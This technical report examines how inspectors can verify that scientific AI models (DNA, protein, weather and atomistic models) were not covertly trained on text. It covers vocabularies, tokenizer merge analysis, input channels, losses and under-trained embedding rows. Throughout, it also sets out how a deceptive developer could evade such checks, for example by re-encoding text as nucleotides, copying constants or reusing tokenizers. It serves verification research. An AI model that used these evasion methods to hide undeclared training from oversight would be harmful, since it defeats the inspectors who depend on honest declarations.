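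The tokenizer switches to nucleotides after a tag that marks the start of DNA. Inside a DNA block, any group containing a character other than a capital A, C, G or T becomes the same "out of vocabulary" token, so English would lose nearly all its content. Outside the block, the tokenizer handles English as any language model's would. The developers' explanation for the extra rows is plausible, and an inspector can test it by checking whether those rows changed during training.

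### Molecules and cells

Chemists often write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. Aspirin is CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O. The letters stand for atoms, an equals sign is a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, and the two 1s mark where a ring closes. Most hydrogen atoms are left implicit. A model that treats each character as a token needs a vocabulary of only a few dozen entries. The vocabulary can run into the thousands if each variant of an atom, such as one with a different electric charge or isotope, has a separate entry.

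The letters for the common atoms can spell a few words but not much prose. The notation also requires brackets and ring numbers to come in pairs. Ordinary text quickly breaks these rules, and free chemistry software will flag it. A developer could still encode ordinary text using only the letters C, N and O, since any chain of them follows the rules, though a chemist would find the resulting molecules absurd.

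Single-cell models take measurements of how active each gene is in one cell, rather than sequences of letters. *Single-cell foundation models*, a review of the field, says that most of these models use genes as tokens. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, so the vocabulary is on that scale. Each gene gets a number, and *Harnessing the Power of Single-Cell Large Language Models with Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning* explains that the tokenizer skips any gene that isn't in the vocabulary.

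Geneformer, one of the best-known models of this type, receives each cell as a ranked list of genes. According to *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, Geneformer's developers compare each gene's activity with its typical level across many cells, which lowers the rank of genes that are highly active everywhere. They then sort the genes from highest to lowest relative activity. In an example from *Tissueformer*, the input starts with gene 5 and then gene 2, because gene 5 had the highest relative activity.

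Ranking the genes makes it hard to pass off English text as cell data, because each gene can appear in the ranking only once. A developer could assign a word to each of the 20,000 gene numbers, which is enough for a decent English vocabulary. But "the" alone appears about a hundred times in 2,000 words of English, so a "cell" made of prose would contain repeats that no real cell has. To avoid repeats, the developer would have to encode the text in the order of the genes, which is possible but takes much more work. Searching the gene names for English words does not help an inspector much, since CAT, KIT, MAX, REST and SET are all real human genes.

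### Vocabularies learned from data

The list of amino acids or the 4,096 groups of nucleotides would come out the same whatever data the developer had. A learned vocabulary depends on the data, so an inspector can extract more from it. The usual method is *byte-pair encoding*, which nearly all modern language models use. It works like this:

1. Split the sample text into words, and each word into single bytes.
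2. Count every pair of neighbouring tokens.
3. Take the most frequent pair, make it a new vocabulary entry, and replace the pair with the new entry throughout the text.
4. Count again and repeat until the vocabulary has reached the size the developer wants.

In English text, *t* and *h* soon merge into *th*, which later merges with *e* to make *the*. The tokenizer file stores these merges in order. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 52nd merge in the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o joins a semicolon to a line break, so that pair was the most frequent one left in the data after 51 merges. Lines often end this way in code but rarely in novels, so the data must have included a lot of code.

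ProtGPT2 applies the method to proteins. Ferruz, Schmidt and Höcker (2022) built it to invent new proteins that resemble natural ones, as described in *ProtGPT2 is a deep unsupervised language model for protein design*. It has 738 million weights and was trained on nearly 50 million sequences, according to *Generative models for protein sequence modeling*. Its vocabulary entries are short runs of amino acids that recur in many proteins, and its vocabulary is as large as those of some English language models. An inspector who only counted the entries would mistake ProtGPT2 for an English language model, but reading a page of them would correct the mistake.

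DNABERT-2, the successor to DNABERT, has a learned vocabulary of DNA fragments of varying length. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *DNABERT-2*, built vocabularies of eight sizes from 2^8 to 2^15. Larger vocabularies shorten the sequences, which saves computing, but each entry appears less often in the training data and the model may learn it less well. They trained models with three of the sizes and chose 2^12, or 4,096. By coincidence, a complete table of six-letter DNA groups also has 4,096 entries (4^6), so here too an inspector has to read the entries to tell the two kinds of vocabulary apart.

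Researchers disagree about whether DNA models should use a learned vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues object to fixed-length groups of nucleotides because deleting one nucleotide shifts every group after it, so two nearly identical sequences can be split into completely different tokens. Li and von Werra tried byte-pair encoding for Carbon but abandoned it because several entries in a learned vocabulary can often continue a sequence correctly, and training penalises the model for predicting a different one from the tokenizer's. In their comparisons of small models with equal training budgets, groups of six nucleotides did best at completing DNA sequences. These comparisons used only one kind of test, but they are more direct evidence than the good results of DNABERT-2, which differed from its predecessor in several ways besides its vocabulary. A developer can therefore have sound scientific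 reasons for either choice.

The starting symbols of a learned vocabulary matter more than its size. Zhou and colleagues started from the characters in their DNA data, so their vocabulary has no entry for any other character. Most language model tokenizers start from all 256 bytes. A tokenizer built that way from proteins alone will still accept English, but will cut it into very small pieces. An inspector can tell the two kinds apart by looking at the first few hundred entries, before the merges begin.

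### Recovering a data mixture from the merges

The order of the merges depends on how often each pair occurred, and Hayase and colleagues showed how to work backwards from the order to the data. Suppose a tokenizer was trained on a mixture of English and protein sequences in unknown proportions, and call the English share α. In this invented example, *th* occurs 20 times and *in* 16 times in every thousand pairs of English, while LL occurs 10 times in every thousand pairs of protein sequence. All other pairs are rarer, and neither kind of data contains the other's pairs.

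If the first merge is *th*, then *th* was at least as common in the mixture as LL, so 20α ≥ 10(1 − α) and the English share α is at least 33 per cent. If the second merge is LL, then LL was at least as common as *in*, so 10(1 − α) ≥ 16α and α is at most 38 per cent. These two merges narrow the English share to a range of five percentage points, and a real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges.

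The general version has *n* categories of data with unknown shares α₁ to αₙ that add up to 1. The investigator takes a sample of each category and applies the tokenizer's merges to it one at a time, counting all the pairs at every step. Write cᵢ(m) for the count in category *i* of the pair *m* that the tokenizer merged next, and cᵢ(p) for the count of some other pair *p*. Then for every step and every other pair,

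α₁c₁(m) + … + αₙcₙ(m) ≥ α₁c₁(p) + … + αₙcₙ(p).

The samples are not the tokenizer's actual data, so their counts are slightly off and there may be no set of shares that satisfies every inequality. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations, with one adjustable allowance for each merge step and one for each pair, and look for the shares that minimize the total violation. This problem is a *linear program*, which standard software can solve. The full program would have tens of billions of inequalities, so they solve it with only a few, add the ones that the solution violates, and solve it again. The easy cases took a few minutes, and commercial tokenizers took up to a day.

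To measure accuracy, they trained 100 tokenizers for each setting on 10 gigabytes of data in known proportions and estimated those proportions from separate samples of up to 1 gigabyte per category. The table converts their scores into typical errors in percentage points. The middle column gives the errors of a simpler method, which assigns each vocabulary entry to the category where it is most common and counts the entries.

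| Mixture | Random guess | Counting entries | Hayase and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 natural languages | 20 | 9 | 0.02 |
| 112 natural languages | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 5 programming languages | 20 | 11 | 0.06 |
| 5 kinds of English text | 20 | 15 | 1.3 |

The method is worst at separating kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, because they share most of their words. It should easily separate English from protein sequences, which have very little in common, but Hayase and colleagues did not test it on biological data.

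They did test two problems that an inspector would face. The first is a sample that doesn't match the tokenizer's training data. When they used Wikipedia text to estimate the mixture of ten languages in the data of tokenizers trained on web pages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points. Guessing would have been off by 12 points. An error of 1.7 points is still small enough to tell whether a tokenizer's data contained a substantial amount of English.

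The other problem is a category that the inspector doesn't know about. When between 1 and 50 of the 112 languages were withheld, the estimates for the remaining languages got worse but stayed much better than guessing. This is only partly reassuring, since the inspector of a declared run cares most about the category that the developer left out. The program divides the data among the categories it has, so English can only get a share if the inspector supplies a sample of English. The inspector has no sample of text in an unknown code, but such text might still produce merges that no mixture of the declared data can explain, and the size of the constraint violations would point to those merges.

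All this is for outsiders who have only the tokenizer. An inspector with access to the declared data can more simply rerun byte-pair encoding on it with the same settings. The procedure uses no random numbers, so the merges should match the tokenizer's, apart from occasional ties between two pairs.

### When the tokenizer comes from somewhere else

A match shows what data the tokenizer was built from, but the model may have been trained on different data. Meta's first Llama model is a likely example. Its developers reported that books made up 4.5 per cent of the model's training data, but Hayase and colleagues estimated 23 per cent from the tokenizer's merges. They suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture.

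Developers also often reuse tokenizers. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's tokenizer. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer come from GPT-3.5, and the other 27,744 are new. In biology, *TRAFICA* trained one version of its model with the vocabulary of DNABERT-2, although its own data came from a particular type of experiment on open stretches of DNA. In Carbon-3B, the English merges reflect text that Alibaba collected for a different model.

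A developer who planned to train on re-encoded text could therefore download a reputable protein tokenizer, whose merges would raise no suspicion. Merges full of English are a reason to check where the tokenizer came from, but its origin may be harmless, as Carbon's is.

Some newer tokenizers have no single list of merges to analyse. *EvoLen* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the human genome into parts that evolution has preserved, parts that change quickly and parts in between. It learns a separate vocabulary from each, then combines the three, giving priority to fragments that occur in the preserved parts. The final file gives each entry a score equal to the square of its length and records no merge order. The design has a scientific motive. With 5,120 entries, the tokenizer kept 27 per cent more of the known binding sites for gene-regulating proteins in one piece than ordinary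 byte-pair encoding did. To apply the method of Hayase and colleagues, an inspector would have to request the three original merge lists.

### Which vocabularies keep text out

Text can be re-encoded in any vocabulary with at least two symbols, so none of these vocabularies rules it out completely. They differ in how much work a developer must do to input text.

The DNA vocabularies built from A, C, G and T alone cannot encode ordinary text, and in practice neither can the gene lists or the chemical notation. To train such a model on text, a developer would first need a program to convert it, and would have to hide either that program or the origin of the converted files. The vocabulary is therefore real evidence that a careless or opportunistic developer did not train the model on ordinary text.

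The vocabularies of ESM-2 and ESMC make training on English text less likely but don't rule it out. Text in capital letters can be tokenized without any extra code, although counting the letters would show that it is very unlike protein. ProtGPT2's vocabulary is at best an equally weak barrier. If its starting symbols include all the bytes, it can encode English unchanged, although in small, inefficient pieces.

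The vocabularies of Evo 2 and Carbon-3B provide no evidence that the models were trained without text. An authority could refuse exemptions to models with open vocabularies, but that would exclude Evo 2, whose data and code are public and easy to check. It could instead require the smallest vocabulary that covers the declared data. Evo 2 would need a few dozen entries for its nucleotides, joining marks and tags, and the change would barely affect the model because its embedding matrix is only about 0.01 per cent of its weights. Developers who wanted to train on text would then at least have to convert it to fit the smaller vocabulary.

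## Input channels and outputs of weather, physics and structure models

An inspector of a weather model has to look at the list of channels, the constants that rescale them, how the layers connect one place with another, and the loss, because the model has no vocabulary to read and its input channels accept any numbers. Models of atoms and protein shapes have the same kinds of features to inspect, and in some of them the physics is much harder to remove.

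### GraphCast from the grid to the loss

GraphCast is a weather model from Google DeepMind. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) describe it in *GraphCast* down to the size of each layer, which makes it a convenient example. The model receives the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It can extend the forecast to ten days by taking its own predictions as input.

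Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), with values at every quarter of a degree of latitude and longitude. The grid has 180 ÷ 0.25 + 1 = 721 rows from pole to pole and 360 ÷ 0.25 = 1,440 columns around the globe, or 1,038,240 points.

Each point has 5 surface variables: temperature two metres above the ground, two components of the wind at ten metres, air pressure at sea level, and precipitation. Another 6 variables (temperature, three components of the wind, humidity, and geopotential, a measure of height) describe the air above at each of 37 pressure levels, from 1,000 hectopascals (hPa) near the ground to 1 hPa high in the stratosphere. Each point therefore has 5 + 6 × 37 = 227 variables, and the whole state has 235,680,480 values.

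The input layer takes in 474 numbers per point:

- 454 weather values, 227 for each of the two states.
- 15 values that a program can calculate in advance for any date. They are the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere and the sine and cosine of the time of day and of the time of year, each for the previous, current and next step.
- 5 fixed values: whether the point is land or sea, the height of the ground, the cosine of the latitude, and the sine and cosine of the longitude.

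An inspector would see these counts in the list of tensor shapes. The first matrix for the grid points is 474 by 512 and the last is 512 by 227. In a language model, one dimension of each matrix would be in the tens of thousands or more.

A latitude-longitude grid crowds its points near the poles, so GraphCast does most of its computation on a more even mesh. It builds this mesh from an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. It splits every triangle into four, pushes the new corners out to the surface of a sphere, and does this six times, which produces 40,962 nodes. It also keeps the long connections from the coarser versions, so information can cross the globe in a few steps. An encoder passes data from the grid to nearby nodes, 16 layers exchange information along the connections, and a decoder passes the result back to the grid. The model has only 36.7 million weights.

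The model applies those same weights at every node, and the program supplies the mesh separately as a list of connections. A developer could replace the globe's mesh with another network without changing the shape of any tensor, so the inspector needs the list that the run used.

GraphCast also depends on stored constants. It rescales its inputs with a mean and a standard deviation for each variable at each pressure level, which Lam and colleagues calculated from data for 1979 to 2015. The model predicts the change over six hours, and the program multiplies this by a third constant, the typical size of such a change. GraphCast has 227 variables, counting each pressure level separately, so there are 681 constants to check.

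The loss is a weighted squared error. For variable *j* at point *i*, it is

sⱼ × wⱼ × aᵢ × (forecast − truth)².

The factor sⱼ puts the variables on a common scale by dividing by the variance of their six-hour changes. The factor wⱼ sets how much each variable counts. In the upper air it is proportional to pressure, so an error at 1,000 hPa counts 20 times as much as one at 50 hPa. Among the surface variables, temperature has a weight of 1 and each of the others 0.1. The factor aᵢ is the area of the grid cell, scaled to average 1. Cells shrink towards the poles roughly with the cosine of the latitude, so a cell on the equator has a weight of about 1.57 and a cell at 60 degrees north has half that. The program adds up the weighted errors across variables and averages them over the grid points and, late in training, over as many as 12 successive forecast steps.

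### WeatherNext 3

Google's current model still has much of this design. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results so far for global probabilistic forecasts. The main inputs are 12 single-level variables and 6 others at 13 pressure levels, 90 in all, on the same quarter-degree grid. The single-level variables also come on a finer grid of 1,801 × 3,600 points, along with 11 channels of satellite images. The model keeps the land-sea mask, ground height, sunlight and calendar inputs, as well as a mesh of 40,962 nodes. Each node now holds 1,024 numbers, and the layers between the encoder and decoder are now 32 transformer layers adapted to the mesh.

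The model has more kinds of output than GraphCast. Besides the gridded variables, it predicts tropical cyclones, and a separate head predicts temperature and dew point at any location, given the location's elevation and whether it is on land or at sea.

The loss has changed too. WeatherNext 3 builds on the method in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), which trains on the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) at each location. In this version, the model makes two forecasts from different random noise, and the score is their average error minus half the gap between them. If the thermometer shows 284.1 and the forecasts are 283.5 and 283.9, the average error is 0.4, half the gap is 0.2, and the score is 0.2. Subtracting half the gap rewards forecasts that differ when the weather is uncertain.

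### Models of atoms and protein shapes

Chemists calculate the forces between atoms with density functional theory (DFT), which is accurate but slow. Meta's UMA models approximate these calculations much faster (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, *UMA*, 2025). For a water molecule, the input is three atomic numbers (8, 1 and 1), nine coordinates, the total charge, the spin and a label for which DFT settings to reproduce. The output is one energy for the whole molecule and three force components for each atom. For crystals, the model can also predict stress.

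Each atomic number selects a starting row of numbers for its atom, so the atomic numbers work like a tiny vocabulary. The rest of the model is much more specialised. Turning a water molecule by 90 degrees leaves its energy unchanged and turns the forces with it. UMA's layers guarantee this behaviour, called *rotational equivariance*, whatever the weights are. The layers also pass information only between atoms less than 6 ångströms (0.6 nanometres) apart.

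UMA's small and medium versions calculate force from the slope of the energy so that simulations conserve energy. Wood and colleagues first train these versions with a separate output head for forces, because that is quicker, and then remove it. An inspector comparing checkpoints would see a tensor disappear partway through the run as a planned part of training.

The usual language-model estimate of six operations per weight per unit of data is far too low here. Wood and colleagues count about 270 operations per weight per atom at the medium model's settings, 45 times as many. They put their training budget at around 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts to require approval. An inspector who used the language-model estimate would wrongly place such a run far below that level.

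AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced in 2024, predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules attached to them. Its input includes the amino-acid sequence, so text could still be re-encoded as protein letters. Its outputs are more restrictive. One head sorts the distance between each pair of amino acids into 64 ranges. Another part starts with random coordinates for all the atoms and refines them step by step, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture.

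The distances between amino acids in a real protein can't take arbitrary values. A chain of 100 amino acids has 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs, but the positions of 100 points have only 3 × 100 − 6 = 294 degrees of freedom, because moving or turning the whole chain changes no distance. Nearly all the distances therefore follow from the others. An inspector can test whether the training targets fit an arrangement in three-dimensional space, which numbers that encode text would almost never do. In almost every protein, the central carbon atoms of neighbouring amino acids are also about 3.8 ångströms apart.

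### How tightly each feature binds a model to its field

**Channel counts and names** are the weakest evidence. A developer can call any column of numbers "temperature at 500 hPa" without changing the arithmetic. Even an honest list may not match the stated total. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a family of weather models from NVIDIA researchers. The paper lists seven surface variables, five others at each of 13 levels, and two extras, which makes 74 channels, but it gives the total as 75. The array sizes match 75. This is probably a slip in the description, but an inspector should ask what the remaining channel contains.

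Stored constants are somewhat better evidence because outsiders can recalculate them. An inspector of GraphCast can download ERA5 and compare all 681 numbers. The constants must also be consistent with one another. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so the average height difference between two pressure levels determines the average temperature between them. Constants computed from raw bytes of text labelled as weather data would fail this check, because every channel would have much the same mean.

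UMA's constants include the calculated energy of an isolated atom of each element, which a chemist with the same software can reproduce. The model also divides its targets by the typical force in the training data. This force should be about 1.1 electronvolts per ångström, based on the dataset sizes and forces that Wood and colleagues publish.

A careful developer can get past this check by copying the constants from a real weather model and rescaling encoded text to fit them. There may also be no public record to compare with. WeatherNext 3 learns to predict PARDIG, a rainfall estimate that comes from another AI model and that Rasp and colleagues describe as experimental. ECMWF is testing forecasts made directly from observations, without a gridded reconstruction like ERA5, according to its *From observations to forecasts* (2026). Records also change, so the inspector has to know which version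 and which years the developer used. ERA5's successor should start to appear towards the end of 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

**Geometry built into the layers** is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on the model. GraphCast's mesh is a list of connections that could be replaced, while UMA's equivariance is part of the arithmetic in every layer and couldn't be removed without writing a different model. An inspector can test for equivariance without trusting the developer's description by rotating a molecule, rerunning the model, and checking that the predicted forces have rotated by the same angle.

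**A loss that only makes sense for a physical system** limits a model's possible training data the most. If a model must compute forces as the slope of a single energy, it can't fit targets that break that rule. Squared error and CRPS, by contrast, work on any numbers. GraphCast's area weights assume a globe, but the loss would still work on other data. A passage of text stored near the North Pole would just count for less than one stored at the equator. One version of ATLAS has a more specific loss term, which compares the strength of wave patterns of each size around the globe, and re-encoded text has no reason to form meaningful waves of this kind.

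This ranking holds only for features that the inspector has confirmed the run used.

### The move to general architectures

The strongest of these features are becoming less common. The alternative is a plain transformer that takes *patches* as input, which are small blocks of neighbouring grid points. The input layer flattens each patch into a row of numbers and multiplies it by one matrix. The model then processes patches as a language model processes tokens. This design works for almost any data that fit in an array, including photographs, sound and numerical series, and such models can even learn language from images of text.

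ATLAS is close to this design. Its backbone is a Diffusion Transformer, which other researchers developed to generate images. ATLAS thins the 721 × 1,440 grid to 181 × 360 points and cuts that into 10,920 patches of two by three points. A second transformer restores the detail afterwards. The main version of the forecasting model has 2.4 billion weights. Based on the published dimensions, the patch layers account for about 1.9 million of them, or less than 0.1 per cent.

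| | GraphCast | WeatherNext 3 | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather channels in one input state | 227 | 90, plus 11 satellite channels | 75 |
| Main grid | 721 × 1,440 | 721 × 1,440, and a finer one | 721 × 1,440, thinned to 181 × 360 |
| Where the backbone works | Mesh of 40,962 nodes | Mesh of 40,962 nodes | 10,920 rectangular patches |
| Backbone | 16 layers that pass messages along the mesh | 32 transformer layers on the mesh | 12 standard transformer layers |
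| Loss | Squared error, weighted by area and pressure | CRPS, weighted by variable | Squared error in the main version |

The backbone that makes the forecast in ATLAS has almost no geography in it, but the second transformer receives the land-sea mask and ground height, and it treats the edges of the map as neighbours where they meet on the globe.

Kossaifi and colleagues compared ATLAS with GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model that works on a mesh. The main version of ATLAS was more accurate for about the first seven days on most variables, after which the difference was too small to detect. They concluded that scaling up a general-purpose model is enough for state-of-the-art forecasts. The comparison covered 28 starting dates in a single year and excluded Google's newer models, so it shows that a general architecture can compete but not that it is the best choice.

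Other weather researchers are divided on how much prior knowledge to build into a model. *Otter Weather* (2026) describes a trend towards models that need less compute and have few built-in assumptions. It criticizes designs with built-in physics for often needing hundreds of GPU-days of training and specially written software. *Searth Transformer* (2026), by contrast, adds knowledge of the Earth to a transformer. It also notes that four well-known weather models, Pangu-Weather, FuXi, FengWu and Aurora, are all based on the Swin Transformer, a design from computer vision.

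The same shift is under way in models of atoms, where the built-in geometry being given up is stronger evidence of training on scientific data. *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (Qu, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes AllScAIP, a model that still calculates forces from the energy but has to learn rotational symmetry from data. In a version with 85 million weights trained on 4 million examples, leaving out extra inputs for angles and distances increased the error in the forces by about 10 per cent. With 102 million examples, leaving them out increased the error by 2.5 per cent and made the energies slightly more accurate. The version without these inputs also ran more than three times as fast.

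*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that models with no enforced physical symmetries can match the best equivariant ones. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) uses a general-purpose transformer and gives AlphaFold 3 as an example of a structure model without built-in equivariance. However, Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, are still developing specialised equivariant designs for very large datasets.

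A plain transformer is therefore no longer a reason for an inspector to doubt a declaration that a model is scientific. Specialised geometry is still good evidence when present, but if an authority required it, honest developers would have to accept slower and perhaps less accurate models.

The inspector can partly make up for the loss by testing behaviour. One test is to rotate a molecule and check whether the predicted forces rotate with it. UMA would pass with random weights, so passing is not evidence about its training. AllScAIP has to learn this symmetry, so if its forces rotate almost exactly with the molecule, it must have trained on a lot of physical data. Similarly, a plain transformer that forecasts real weather well must have learned from weather data. Neither test can rule out that the developer also trained the model on something else.

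### Whether a grid of numbers can carry text

One objection to this evidence is that a large grid of real numbers can hold any kind of data. At one byte per value, a single GraphCast state could hold 236 million characters, or several hundred novels. GraphCast's development data covered 39 years at six-hour intervals, or about 57,000 states. Filled with text, that many states would hold 13 trillion bytes, or roughly 3 trillion subword tokens, which is more than some large language models were trained on.

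GraphCast has room for text, but its squared-error loss would make it hard for the model to learn from it. Suppose the developer writes each character as its byte value, and the next letter is equally likely to be A (65) or Y (89). The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 77, so the model would learn to predict M, which is never the right letter in this case.

The developer could fix this by giving each character its own channel, with a 1 in the correct character's channel and 0 in the others. The best prediction in each channel is then the probability of that character, which is what a language model learns. GraphCast's 227 channels are enough for the ordinary English characters, but each grid point could then hold only one character, so the 57,000 states would carry about 13 billion subword tokens instead of 3 trillion. Anyone inspecting a captured batch would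 also see columns of ones and zeros where temperatures should be.

GraphCast's mesh also makes it poorly suited to text. There are about 25 grid points for every node, so the model has to compress more than 11,000 weather values into the 512 numbers at each node. This works for weather because neighbouring points have similar values. Text contains much less repetition, so most of it would be lost on the way to other parts of the grid. A developer could avoid the mesh by keeping each passage within one grid point, but would then make little use of the model's main layers. With 36.7 million weights, GraphCast is also too small to become a capable language model.

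UMA would be even harder to misuse. It ignores the order in which the developer lists the atoms, so they would have to encode the order of the letters in the coordinates, most simply by placing the atoms along a straight line. Rotating a straight line about its own axis leaves it unchanged, so an equivariant model can only predict forces that point along the line. The two force components perpendicular to the line are always zero and can't carry information.

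These arguments are much weaker for the newer weather models. ATLAS's patches hold 450 numbers each, enough to give every entry in a language model's vocabulary its own pattern, and any patch can exchange information with any other. Its probabilistic training removes the problem with averages, because the model learns to produce one plausible outcome at a time and could output A in one sample and Y in the next. Thinning the grid would destroy text written at every grid point, but a developer could write the text on the coarser grid instead. The backbone has 2.4 billion weights, which makes it as large as many small language models.

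## Telling trained vocabulary entries from unused ones

Several scientific models have vocabulary entries that their declared training data does not use. ESMC has 31 rows without a symbol, half of Evo 2's 512 rows are spare, and Carbon-3B has about 150,000 rows for English word pieces although its developers trained it only on DNA and RNA. These rows may be harmless, or they may hold an alphabet for data that the developer did not declare. Training affects used and unused rows differently, so an inspector with the weights can often tell them apart.

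### Why honest models have spare rows

The most common reason for unused entries is speed. Developers add rows, called *padding*, until the vocabulary reaches a size that the chips process efficiently, usually a multiple of a number such as 64 or 128. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vocabulary of 50,257 entries padded to 50,304 rows, or 393 × 128.

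NVIDIA's code for training ESM-2 pads the vocabulary to a multiple of 128 by default, so the standard protein vocabulary of 33 entries becomes 128 rows. Padding alone is therefore not a sign of deceit. However, the 95 spare rows happen to be exactly enough to hold the printable characters of ASCII, the basic English character set (52 letters, 10 digits, 32 punctuation marks and the space).

Developers also reserve vocabulary entries for later use. AI21's language model Jamba has more than 1,500 special tokens that were never used in training. According to *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), the DNA model GENERator has 32 reserved special tokens in addition to its 4,096 tokens for groups of six nucleotides. Some of these special tokens mark the type of species or gene.

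Byte vocabularies have unused entries because they include all 256 byte values, whether or not the data contain them. Even ordinary text leaves 13 of the values unused, because UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, never uses them.

A tokenizer may be trained on different data than the model that uses it. GPT-2's vocabulary has an entry for the string SolidGoldMagikarp, which hardly ever appears in the training data of some later models that use the same tokenizer. These models can behave strangely when given the string, such as failing to repeat it. Researchers call such entries *glitch tokens*, and most methods an inspector can use to tell trained entries from unused ones come from attempts to find them.

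### How training treats a row it never uses

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find such entries from the weights. It relies on the input and output rows that a language model has for each token. The input row is the token's entry in the embedding matrix, and the model uses the output row to calculate the token's score as a possible prediction. Some models use one matrix for both, and their embeddings are then called *tied*.

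In a model with separate matrices, an input row affects the loss only when its token appears in the batch. If the token never appears, the training program has no reason to change the row. But most training programs also apply *weight decay*, which shrinks weights slightly at every step to stop them from growing too large. If the learning rate at step *t* is ηₜ and the strength of the decay is λ, the length of an unused row after *T* steps is

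starting length × (1 − η₁λ) × (1 − η₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ).

With a learning rate of 0.0004 and a weight decay of 0.1, an unused row loses 0.004 per cent of its length per step, so its length halves about every 17,000 steps. Rows in regular use also decay, but updates from the data keep restoring them.

Output rows behave differently because every training step affects all of them. The score of token *i* is the dot product of its output row with *h*, the model's internal state at that position. Training raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all others. For a token that is never correct, each prediction moves the row by −η × pᵢ × h, where η is the learning rate and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the token. Unused rows all move away from the same internal states, so they end up pointing in much the same direction.

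Land and Bartolo turn these two effects into two indicators. For models with separate matrices, they use the length of the input row eᵢ, which has *d* numbers:

‖eᵢ‖ = √(eᵢ₁² + eᵢ₂² + … + eᵢd²).

A very short row suggests an unused token. For tied models, they start with a few entries that they know to be unused and average their output rows to get a reference row *u*. They then calculate the *cosine distance* of every output row oᵢ from it:

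Cᵢ = 1 − (oᵢ · u) / (‖oᵢ‖ × ‖u‖).

The distance is 0 for a row that points the same way as *u* and 1 for a row at right angles to it. If *u* is (−3, −4), the row (−6, −8) has a distance of 0 and the row (4, −3) has a distance of 1.

NVIDIA's ESM-2 code ties the two matrices, so an inspector of a model trained with it would need the cosine distance from a reference. The padding rows are the obvious reference, but they are also the rows under suspicion. One solution is to add dummy tokens that never occur in the training data and use the average of their rows as the reference, as *MUTANT* (2025) did in its comparison of tokenizers for Indian languages. An inspector involved before training starts could ask for the same.

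The indicators rank the tokens but provide no threshold, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2 per cent with three prompts that should make the token easy for the model to produce. The first gives many examples of a device repeating its input exactly, the second shows an assistant explaining what a phrase means, and the third is a sentence about a repeating phrase, followed by the token over and over. They counted a token as confirmed as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1 per cent on all three. All three prompts contain English sentences, so none would work unchanged on a DNA model, though an inspector could try the third without its opening sentence.

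### Results from language models

Land and Bartolo's main results cover 24 models. For each model, they typically confirmed 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens they tested as under-trained. These confirmed tokens made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the whole vocabulary. The table shows part of the range.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
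| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

GPT-NeoX had few tokens confirmed as under-trained because its developers built the tokenizer from the same data they used to train the model. GPT-J took its tokenizer from GPT-2 and had three times as many of these tokens as GPT-2 XL. The two Gemma models share a vocabulary but have very different counts, so the prompts used for confirmation partly measure how a model behaves, not just whether its tokens were trained. An inspector should therefore give more weight to the indicators than to the prompt results.

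The best evidence for the indicators comes from OLMo v1.7, a model with public training data. Both indicators closely matched how often each token appeared in that data, from almost absent tokens to the most common. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on nearly all of OLMo's tokens and confirmed 191 as undertrained. The most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens included 175 of these.

Liu and colleagues tested row length on a much larger scale, searching 291 open model repositories for input rows shorter than 10^-6 whose tokens a tokenizer could produce. They found such rows in 67 of the 190 models with separate input and output matrices and in none of the 101 tied models, as the theory predicts. In OLMoE, another model with public data, 251 rows were this short. None of their tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens, and every token that did appear had a row length between 0.11 and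 0.60.

That sample was less than 0.01 per cent of OLMoE's training data, so on its own it can't show that the 251 tokens were absent from the rest. But 250 of the rows had lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 × 10^-12, about what the decay formula gives for a row whose token never appeared in training. The remaining row had a length of 6.5 × 10^-7. Possibly its token last appeared partway through training, and the row decayed from then on.

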